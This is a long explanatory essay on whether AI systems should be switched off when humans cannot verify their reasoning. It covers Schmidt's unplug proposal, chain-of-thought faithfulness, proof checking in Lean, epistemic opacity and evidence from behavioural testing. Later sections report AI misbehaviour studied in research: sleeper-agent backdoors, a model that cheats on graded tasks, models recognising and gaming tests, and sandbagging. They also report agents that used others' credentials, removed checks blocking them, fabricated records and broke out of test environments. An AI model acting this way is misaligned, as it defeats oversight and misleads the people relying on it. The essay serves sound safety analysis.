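# Should AI Systems Be Shut Off When Humans Can No Longer Verify Their Reasoning?

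## The proposal to switch off AI systems that humans cannot follow

Modern AI systems can solve problems by routes that not even their builders can fully trace. Some people think such a system should stay off, or out of use, until somebody can follow what it does. The best-known proponent is Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later wrote about AI with the diplomat Henry Kissinger. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a Noema interview from the Biden years, Schmidt described a near future with millions of AI agents, language models that can learn something new and act on it. He said the agents would start to work together, and that some people expect them to develop their own language, after which humans would not understand what the models were doing. He asked whether people should then "literally unplug the computer," and said that agents communicating and acting in ways humans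 do not understand were "the limit, in my view."

Noema printed the proposal to unplug such systems as a question, which Schmidt answered in a 2025 TED interview transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. He asked the audience to imagine that each of them was an agent, taking in English and putting out English, until one of them decided that a private computer language would be more efficient. The correct response, he said, is to "unplug you", because onlookers would have no idea what that agent was doing, which might be something really bad or something amazing. He would therefore unplug an agent once people could no longer watch what it was doing, even without any sign of harm. He also said that agents typically talk to each other in English, so he was describing a situation that had not yet arisen.

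By September 2026, Schmidt's answer to a future of incomprehensible AI was no longer phrased as a question. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), from a Bosnian news site, reported it as "switch it off". Mondo's *Bivši šef Gugla upozorava* carried a longer version, credited to the Times of India, with the same millions of agents and thousand-step "recipes" as the Noema interview, so the newspapers were probably repeating old remarks. That same month, Gardels (2026), Schmidt's interviewer at Noema, asked in the subtitle of *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* whether to "pace the frontier" or pull the plug.

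### What Schmidt would and would not switch off

Schmidt proposes unplugging only the particular system that has crossed a line, while work on other systems continues. At TED, his interviewer mentioned that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, had just urged laboratories to stop developing agents capable of autonomous action. Schmidt called the worry legitimate but rejected the remedy, arguing that stopping things does not really work in a globally competitive market. He wanted guardrails instead. In a March 2026 conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said he was "not suggesting slowing anything down", and that no government or single company could stop AI development anyway.

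Schmidt has given more than one condition for unplugging an AI system, and press reports tend not to distinguish them clearly. At TED, he said the industry believes people should want to unplug a system if it improves itself in ways they cannot control, gets direct access to weapons, or copies itself elsewhere without permission. He returns most often to the first condition, recursive self-improvement. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reported an ABC News interview in which Schmidt said that once a system can improve itself, people need to think seriously about unplugging it, and that somebody had better have a hand on the plug.

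Self-improvement and illegibility can occur separately. If a system rewrote its own training code every night and logged each change in plain English, engineers could follow every step and still worry about where it was heading. A model that never changes after its release can also reach an answer by steps that nobody can trace. Schmidt himself combined the two in a Harvard talk, part of which Nikola transcribed in *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*. In his story, computers begin talking in a language people cannot understand, their collective intelligence shoots up, and "we're going to unplug them all". Because both things happen, a listener cannot tell which one triggers the shutdown.

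The difference matters because the two conditions may arrive at different times. In December 2025, Schmidt said that systems learning on their own was "not true today" and that people had not agreed on where to stop, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). In March 2026 he again said it was not happening yet. Sundar Pichai, Google's current chief executive, told Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* in 2026 that the industry was "pretty far from the end state", though he also described agents already helping researchers build new models. Whether people can follow the systems they have now is a separate question about what happens between an input and an output, and a model can be hard to follow as soon as its developer finishes training it.

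### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions arranged in layers. The results depend on billions of stored numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. Developers start with random weights, run the network on a stretch of text, and compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developers repeat this an enormous number of times, and in later rounds they reward answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Engineers don't set the weights by hand or write in rules for tasks such as subtraction.

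The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might be given this problem: A train sets out with 48 passengers. At the first stop, 19 get off and twice as many get on. How many are now aboard?

Software splits the question into a few dozen tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the network's layers, and each layer combines them with its weights to produce new numbers, called activations. The network then produces a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually one with a high score. This process is called a forward pass, and it produces a single token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the next pass on the result. The weights stay fixed throughout, but the activations depend on the text.

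A model might answer the train problem by outputting "67" immediately. A single forward pass then has to do all the work, including finding the 29 passengers who stayed on and the 38 who boarded. If the model represents those two figures at all, it does so only as patterns in its activations. The answer is correct, but a reader has no intermediate steps to check.

A reasoning model, by contrast, has been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It might write "48 − 19 = 29. Twice 19 is 38. 29 + 38 = 67." This text is called its chain of thought. Writing it takes around twenty forward passes, one for each token. When the model reaches the last sum, the text already contains 29 and 38, so the next pass can take them as input. In Noema, Schmidt describes chain-of-thought reasoning more loosely but includes the same loop, in which a user asks for the first step of a recipe,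 feeds the answer back in, and asks for the next step. He expected recipes of a thousand steps within five years. The maximum length of such a chain depends partly on the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at one time.

A schoolchild could check the chain of thought in the train example. If the model had doubled the wrong number and written "twice 29 is 58", the error would be visible. But the text does not show how one forward pass turned "48 − 19 =" into "29". A person would borrow from the tens column, and the network may well do something else. The final 67 could also have come from a parallel computation that depended little on the written steps. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and only experiments can establish how often it does.

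Schmidt's scenario removes the part that people can read. In a version of the example with a shipping network instead of the train, a few hundred agents would replace the one model and trade messages in a compressed code of their own. An overseer would still have the original instructions, the ships' eventual movements, and a vast quantity of activations, but not the lines that the schoolchild was checking. People can also fail to follow an argument in good English if it is too long or too difficult for them.

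### Why access to every weight is not yet an explanation

It may seem odd to call any of this hidden, because the developer has every weight. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough disk space can have them too. They can all rerun any forward pass and record every activation, which is far better access than anyone has to a human brain.

A person can have a complete record of a computation and still not understand it. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights. Reading all of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would have seen only a list of unlabeled decimals. As a rule of thumb, a standard network performs about two operations per weight for each token, so producing the single token "29" takes about 140 billion multiplications and additions. Anyone with a calculator could check any one of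 these operations, but none of them is the step "subtract the passengers who left from the passengers who set out".

An ordinary computer program for the same problem would contain that step as a line of code that subtracts one named quantity from another and stores the result under a name such as "remaining". A stranger could point to the line, say what would happen if the minus became a plus, and predict the program's answer for a train that nobody had tried. In a trained network, a quantity like 29 tends to be spread across many activations that also help to represent other things. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. It involves finding such patterns, working out what they stand for, and showing that changing them alters the answer as predicted. Until somebody has done this for the behaviour in question, the computation is opaque,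 meaning that people cannot inspect or interpret its steps, even though every number in it is available.

Schmidt raised another side of the same gap in the Noema interview. He asked how developers can tell what a model has learned after they train it on new data. They can ask it all the old questions, but if it has discovered something completely new, they may never think to ask about it. The system cannot simply list everything it has learned, and developers cannot print out its contents like database records, so they have to probe it piece by piece.

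### Three answers

One group would keep opaque systems from some or all uses until they meet a stated condition, for example that outside experts can check an explanation of how the system reaches its decisions. Schmidt's proposal to unplug systems is the emergency form, for a system that is already running. Milder forms would keep unexplained systems only from particular jobs, such as criminal sentencing. Supporters include some safety researchers and executives, and some lawyers who think people have a right to the reasons for decisions made about them. Their argument can draw on a statement by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, that it is unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how powerful systems work. As in Schmidt's TED example, the argument requires only that people cannot tell whether a given opaque system is dangerous.

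Others would keep using the systems while developing ways to understand them. They propose having people or, more often, other AI models monitor a model's chain of thought, actions or activations for signs of trouble, and having AI systems explain to humans what other AI systems are doing. Many interpretability researchers hold this view, as do many people at the companies that build the largest models. Schmidt is partly in this group too. In Noema he predicted that oversight would end up as "AI checking AI", because the job is too hard for human monitors alone, and he wanted private companies to do the verifying. At TED he asked for provenance, a record of where things came from, and for the ability to observe what agents do. He can consistently hold both positions, because nobody would need to switch the systems off if monitoring worked. The two groups disagree about what to do while monitoring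 works only some of the time.

A third answer is that testing a system's behaviour is enough, and that humans do not need to understand its reasoning. Developers should test a system on a wide range of cases, record how it performs in use, and restrict it where it fails. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that pharmacologists cannot fully explain, and employers trust staff without examining their brains. The philosopher Alex John London has defended a view of this kind for medical software, putting demonstrated accuracy ahead of explanation. The government institutes that Schmidt praised in Noema measure and monitor the most advanced models, which provides some of the evidence this approach needs, though someone can value such tests without thinking they are sufficient. On this view, a model that has solved ten thousand varied train problems is fit to solve the next one, even if nobody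 can explain how it gets from 48 to 67.

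## What it means for reasoning to be too complex to verify

A rule to shut off AI systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow has to define "follow." People who call a model's reasoning too complex to verify may mean any of five problems, and some of these would not trigger the rule.

Sometimes the reasoning is not visible. A chatbot might answer a question about a tax return and show only a short summary of its reasoning, while the full chain of thought stays on the company's servers. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a summary can omit the hedging and self-correction that a reader would need to judge the model's confidence. The company can still read the original, so a rule that shuts off only systems whose reasoning nobody can follow would not apply to this chatbot. The rule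 would apply if the model did the same work entirely in its activations, because nobody could read it.

The messages of Schmidt's agents, in their private language, are visible but unreadable. He proposed unplugging for exactly this case.

A model can also write clear reasons that had little to do with its answer. Suppose somebody adds a note to the train problem saying that a professor believes the answer is 67. The model might copy the number and then write out the three sums as if it had worked them out. The text is readable and the arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful. If the professor had said 77, the model might have defended 77. Experimenters plant hints like this to measure how often models do this. A shutdown rule would not apply, because readers would think they were following the reasoning.

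Even a faithful text can be too long or too advanced for its reader. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a model inspected a program for security flaws. It wrote that if a null character, the zero that marks the end of a piece of text, appeared in the middle of the input, the program would underestimate the text's length, reserve too little memory, and overflow it when copying. This is wrong because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures length, but only a reader who knows that can see the mistake. Whether a shutdown rule applies here therefore depends on who the reader is.

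Finally, people may follow every step and still be unable to check the conclusion. A model might recommend that a coastal town build its sea wall five metres high instead of four, based on the storms it predicts over the next fifty years. The town's engineers can follow the argument, so the shut-off rule would not apply. But they will not learn for decades whether the advice was good, and even then a single mild or severe winter would not be enough evidence.

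*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) puts similar requirements in sequence. A model's chain of thought has to exist, be readable and be faithful, and a monitor then has to catch the harmful behaviour. An early failure hides later ones, since nobody can check an unreadable text against the model's computation. A rule that shuts off systems whose reasoning people cannot follow would therefore stop the agents with the private language but leave the model with the made-up reasons running. The made-up reasons may be more dangerous, because readers have no cause to look further.

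### Checking the result and checking the process

A person can often check a result without checking the process that produced it. One example is finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051. A simple method is to divide 8051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone given the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 83 × 97.

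A cleverer solver might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone else might guess. Either way, the factors multiply to 8051, so a person who only wants the factors does not need to know how the solver found them. With larger numbers, finding the factors becomes far harder than checking them. No known method could factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on ordinary computers within a human lifetime, but a laptop can multiply the factors back together in well under a second.

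The shortcut does not work for every claim. If the solver says that 8053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the checker has nothing to multiply. A checker working by hand would have to repeat the solver's whole search by trying all 24 primes up to 89. People often want an AI system to make this kind of claim, such as that a program contains no security flaw or that a plan has no dangerous side effects.

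Checking a result also doesn't show what else the system did. A program that returned the factors 83 and 97 could have sent the user's files to a stranger while it ran, and multiplying the two numbers would still confirm its answer. Someone who worries about what a system is doing, as Schmidt does, needs to check more than its answers.

In research mathematics the result is a proof, so checking it means checking the steps. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review, unlike in competitions with short answers. Experts can also be wrong at first. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one attempt seemed likely to be correct until experts and other readers criticised it.

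Even answer keys written by experts may contain errors. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test made of unpublished physics problems, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the organisers showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. The physicists could recognise the errors once the model had located them, which is much easier than finding them.

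The town with the sea wall has no known correct answer to compare against and cannot wait for the result. It can check whether the tide records are real, whether the storm model would have predicted past storms, and whether the costs add up. These all check the process, so the town has far more reason than the owner of a factoring program to insist on reasoning its engineers can read.

### How software checks a proof that nobody has read

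Mathematicians can now have software check every step of an argument that no person has read. They do this with a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely. Lean expands a proof into elementary steps, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. One rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

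The kernel could itself contain a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

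Alpöge does not yet understand the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes his warning that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Under a strict rule against reasoning that no person can follow, he would have had to stop when, he says, Claude "far outpaced me", and mathematicians would not have a theorem that they have excellent grounds to believe.

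Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that the statement matches what they meant, and small mistakes in it matter. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so 10 − 19 equals 0. A carelessly written theorem about train passengers could therefore let 19 people leave a carriage that held 10, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

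For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched a statement already in Mathlib. Most new results have no existing statement to match, and people make mistakes when they write one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 formal statements that people had written and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited them and found mistakes in 11. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tests software that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four specialists compared the output for 20 papers with the originals and found 21 places where the Lean version departed from the paper, although Lean had accepted everything.

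The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 had both problems, unchecked proofs and imperfect statements. They were written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version and that OpenAI itself described the manuscripts as raw research data.

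The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, thought seven were relevant, and found that Lean had checked one.

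Without a Lean version, somebody has to read the text. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it immediately if he had been refereeing it for a journal, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

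A Lean version does not always settle the matter either. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points to a manuscript in the collection about simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The manuscript requires the shape to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this condition, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation.

The formal proofs are also hard to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib, which is written mostly by human mathematicians. Proofs usually state intermediate claims to save work later, but these claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Someone trying to learn why a theorem is true would have to find the useful steps among many that do nothing.

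### Whether a check can replace understanding

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used a computer to check each one. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, says that no human can check the proof because it relies on a computer.

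In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they trusted the machine and its program, much as a chemist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on a kind of experiment, and that accepting the theorem required changing the idea of what a proof is.

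Swart (1980) replied that people can reasonably regard all mathematical truths as a priori, or independent of experience, however they arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem. The philosopher Paul Teller answered that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that being surveyable is not what makes it a proof. A human reader also relies on memory and eyesight, which both fail more often than a computer does.

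In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. This moved most of the trust from a special-purpose program to a small kernel that people can read. Tymoczko would still be right that the kernel has to run on a physical machine. The computer proofs also did not provide the explanation he found lacking. *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, which Thomas wrote in the late 1990s after helping to produce a simpler computer proof, describes the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

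The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called the wider problem epistemic opacity. In a 2004 account quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), he applied the term to computer simulations because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. He later defined a stronger kind of opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains. A process is essentially opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know every step that matters. A weather simulation is essentially opaque to an unaided human, even if its steps are simple arithmetic, because the human would die long before checking them all.

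Humphreys added representational opacity to cover neural networks, whose internal patterns may not match any concept that people have words for. A person who lived long enough could finish checking the weather simulation, but more time would not give them the concepts they lack for understanding the network.

One reply is that people can have good reason to trust a method without knowing how it works. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a version of this called computational reliabilism, which holds that an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its output. This is a philosophical argument for testing a system's behaviour instead of its reasoning. Such testing works well for tomorrow's weather, because forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. It is harder for the sea wall, because a model built last year has no track record of fifty-year advice.

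Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to a 72news.ru report on an MIT Technology Review extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. He finds this completely unacceptable, even when the solutions are right, because for him the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles.

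In 2016 Krenn's program MELVIN, which combined the building blocks of quantum experiments, produced a design that made so little sense that he suspected a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. Krenn and Champion (2026) write that laboratories have since carried out many experiments that programs from Krenn's group found. They say that each solution must contain ideas people can learn from, but that extracting them can be extremely hard.

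Krenn's objection does not call for shutting off any system. An experiment that works for unknown reasons may be safe, but he considers the physics unfinished. He wants tools that break a solution into manageable pieces, and he thinks neural networks may provide such tools. Researchers have tried something similar by teaching chess grandmasters ideas from a chess program.

### Who has to be able to verify it

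Humphreys treated opacity as relative to a particular agent, and a shutdown rule has to do the same. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the point with three kinds of system. Some are opaque only to people without technical training, some are too large for even a trained person to examine in practice, and some are systems no human could understand, even in principle.

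If any user must be able to follow a system, almost all software fails, including programs that an engineer could explain line by line. Requiring that an expert be able to follow it is more reasonable, but experts need time. Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor who had worked as a student on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, spent five days on the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. In *‘I don’t know if this is going to turn out well.’* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), he said he was still not quite convinced. A rule that required an expert's approval within a week would have counted that proof as too complex, but a rule that allowed a year might not have.

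A team could approve every line of a proof without anybody understanding the proof. At ten seconds a line, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about 24 years to read the Riemann proof, while a hundred people could finish in three months. But each of them would have read only a hundredth of the argument, and ten seconds is far too little time for a difficult line.

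Machines extend what a person can check, but the choice of machine matters. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules that a programmer can read, whereas another AI model's judgement is itself opaque. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the mistaken analysis of the null character, even though it had the program, the written reasoning and a reference answer. A human expert with the same materials rejected the analysis. Across the reasoning of three different models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. But AI models also found the 11 mistaken statements in the *Annals* collection after human reviewers had passed them.

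| What needs checking | Any user | One expert | A team | A person with machine help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 × 97 = 8051 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The null-character analysis | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Not if they rely on Li and colleagues' AI jury |
| An OpenAI manuscript with no Lean version | No | Sometimes, given enough time | More often | Yes, if somebody formalises it correctly |
| The Riemann proof | No | No | Each line, but not the whole | Yes, with Lean |
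| The sea-wall advice | Little of it | The reasons, but not the outcome | The reasons, but not the outcome | The reasons, but not the outcome |

The Riemann proof is too complex to verify if a human expert must check it unaided, but not if the expert can use Lean. Software helps much less with the sea wall. It could check the arithmetic and rerun the storm model, but the town would still have to decide whether to believe the assumptions about the next fifty years.

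## The case for withholding systems until they are understood

People who would withhold opaque AI systems until they are understood worry about danger, fairness, or both. The argument from danger is that a system might do serious harm in a way that no test had revealed. The argument from fairness is that a person refused parole or a loan deserves to know why. These arguments apply to different systems. A crude scoring program can treat a prisoner unfairly even though it cannot plot anything. An agent that runs a company's servers may be dangerous without ever making a decision about an individual.

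### The safety argument

Supporters put the argument about danger in various ways, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable AI system could have harmful aims that its developers never intended.
2. Testing the system's behaviour cannot rule this out.
3. Only insight into the system's reasoning could rule it out.
4. A system with such aims could do grave harm.
5. Developers should therefore withhold the system until they have that insight.

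A system can have aims without being conscious or malicious. A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that lead there, and if its opponent blocks one route, it takes another.

Researchers have built models with hidden harmful tendencies. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The tendency survived standard safety training. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and penalised it, the models became better at recognising their trigger.

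One objection is that the researchers planted that fault themselves. A 2026 Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes, came closer to an accident. To learn what malformed practice tasks do to a model, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks. It refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it stopped refusing such requests when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The researchers chose the bad environments on purpose, so the experiment shows that training can go wrong in this way but not how often it does.

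Hacker Opus may have had various bad habits rather than a coherent aim. The argument for withholding systems until they are understood still holds, because a habit that appears in use but not in tests can also do damage.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to maintain its computers. Its engineers worry that the agent might ignore a warning and delete the backups of patient records to free disk space. They run 3,000 trials in which the agent sees such a warning, and it obeys every time.

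If the agent's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 1 in 12 trillion for a failure rate of 1% and about 5% for a rate of 0.1%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

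| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million real tasks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The hospital might accept a failure rate of up to 0.1% if it kept a second set of backups elsewhere. At the same rate, a developer whose agents perform a million tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, even three million trials without a failure might not be enough.

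The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of the agent's real work. That would be false if, for example, the test warnings were in English and the hospital's were in Portuguese. The problem would be worse if the agent could tell a trial from a real task.

The agent might delete backups only when it does not suspect a test. If it suspected one in 80% of trials but only 10% of real tasks, only about 600 of the 3,000 trials could have revealed the deletions. By the rule of three, its failure rate when it suspects nothing could be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%. It would suspect nothing in 90% of real tasks, so its overall failure rate in the hospital could be as high as 0.45%, four and a half times the limit the engineers reported. If the agent recognised every trial, 3,000 clean runs would be compatible with any failure rate.

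### Whether models recognise tests

Models have been good at spotting tests since at least 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an experiment in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often.

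A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. Much like the hospital's trials, the test measured whether an agent respects warnings. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the Codex cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

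All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the concern that models behave better when tested. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

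Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Announcing a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose for it moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample. Exame (2026) points out that the figures count only suspicions the models wrote down, and do not show that any model meant to hide something. OpenAI warns in a separate post that reasoning about tests and oversight may not remain visible in the chain of thought.

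Evidence from Anthropic's models points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment.

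Anthropic researchers tried to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's recognition of tests by inhibiting a pattern of activations associated with being tested, according to the company's report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below the level of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is more direct evidence than a model's remarks, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the behaviour change.

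For anyone correcting a failure rate, how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour matters more than how often it occurs. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, the hospital's engineers would not know whether to raise or lower their 0.1% failure rate.

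The problem will probably get worse. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each new generation of models is better at recognising tests, so a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may already recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models might also "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

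Developers have responded by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would handle them. This helps with ordinary chat, but testing agents still requires simulating their tools' replies, and a model may detect inconsistencies in them.

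Tests can still find serious faults. In addition to standard tests and monitoring of real use, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits, in which other AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI also found that its models behaved more safely in production after it turned real incidents into tests and used them to improve the models.

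The second premise is therefore true in the sense that tests cannot rule out a hidden aim, especially one that rarely affects behavior. It would be false if it meant that tests reveal nothing, because if an agent failed one trial in ten, a hospital would not need to read its activations to reject it.

### Whether only insight would do

The hospital could instead deny the agent permission to delete backups. The agent's aims would then matter much less. An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, makes a general case for this approach. It argues that overseers need not learn why a financial agent hedged a particular currency, as long as the agent stays within fixed risk limits and people can step in if it doesn't.

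Limits on an agent work only if somebody has anticipated the harm and the agent cannot get around them. *Suspicious Minds*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026), opens with a list of agents that broke out of test environments or into other organisations' computers that year. The more capable an agent is, the less an overseer can rely on a barrier that only weaker systems have tested.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) attacks the third premise more broadly. It defines the fallacy as making mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about how a system works internally, the decisive condition for deployment. The paper argues that such evidence is unnecessary when outputs can be checked independently, as Lean checks proofs. It also argues that the evidence is insufficient, because a hospital could understand a system perfectly and still have nobody monitoring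 it or able to withdraw it.

They cite a clinical experiment by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal activity and how well the model's output reflected them. A model can contain information about a danger and still fail to give the right answer, and understanding this did not let researchers correct it. This is a good reason not to rely on interpretability to fix models. It is a weaker objection to withholding them, because a hospital that could see a hazard inside its agent but could not correct it would have an excellent reason to leave the agent off.

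Konrad and colleagues also concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary "where it is the uniquely reliable signal." The safety argument concerns exactly that situation. They would reject a rule requiring a mechanistic explanation of every AI system before use, but their objections apply much less to requiring one for a powerful agent that can tell when it is being tested.

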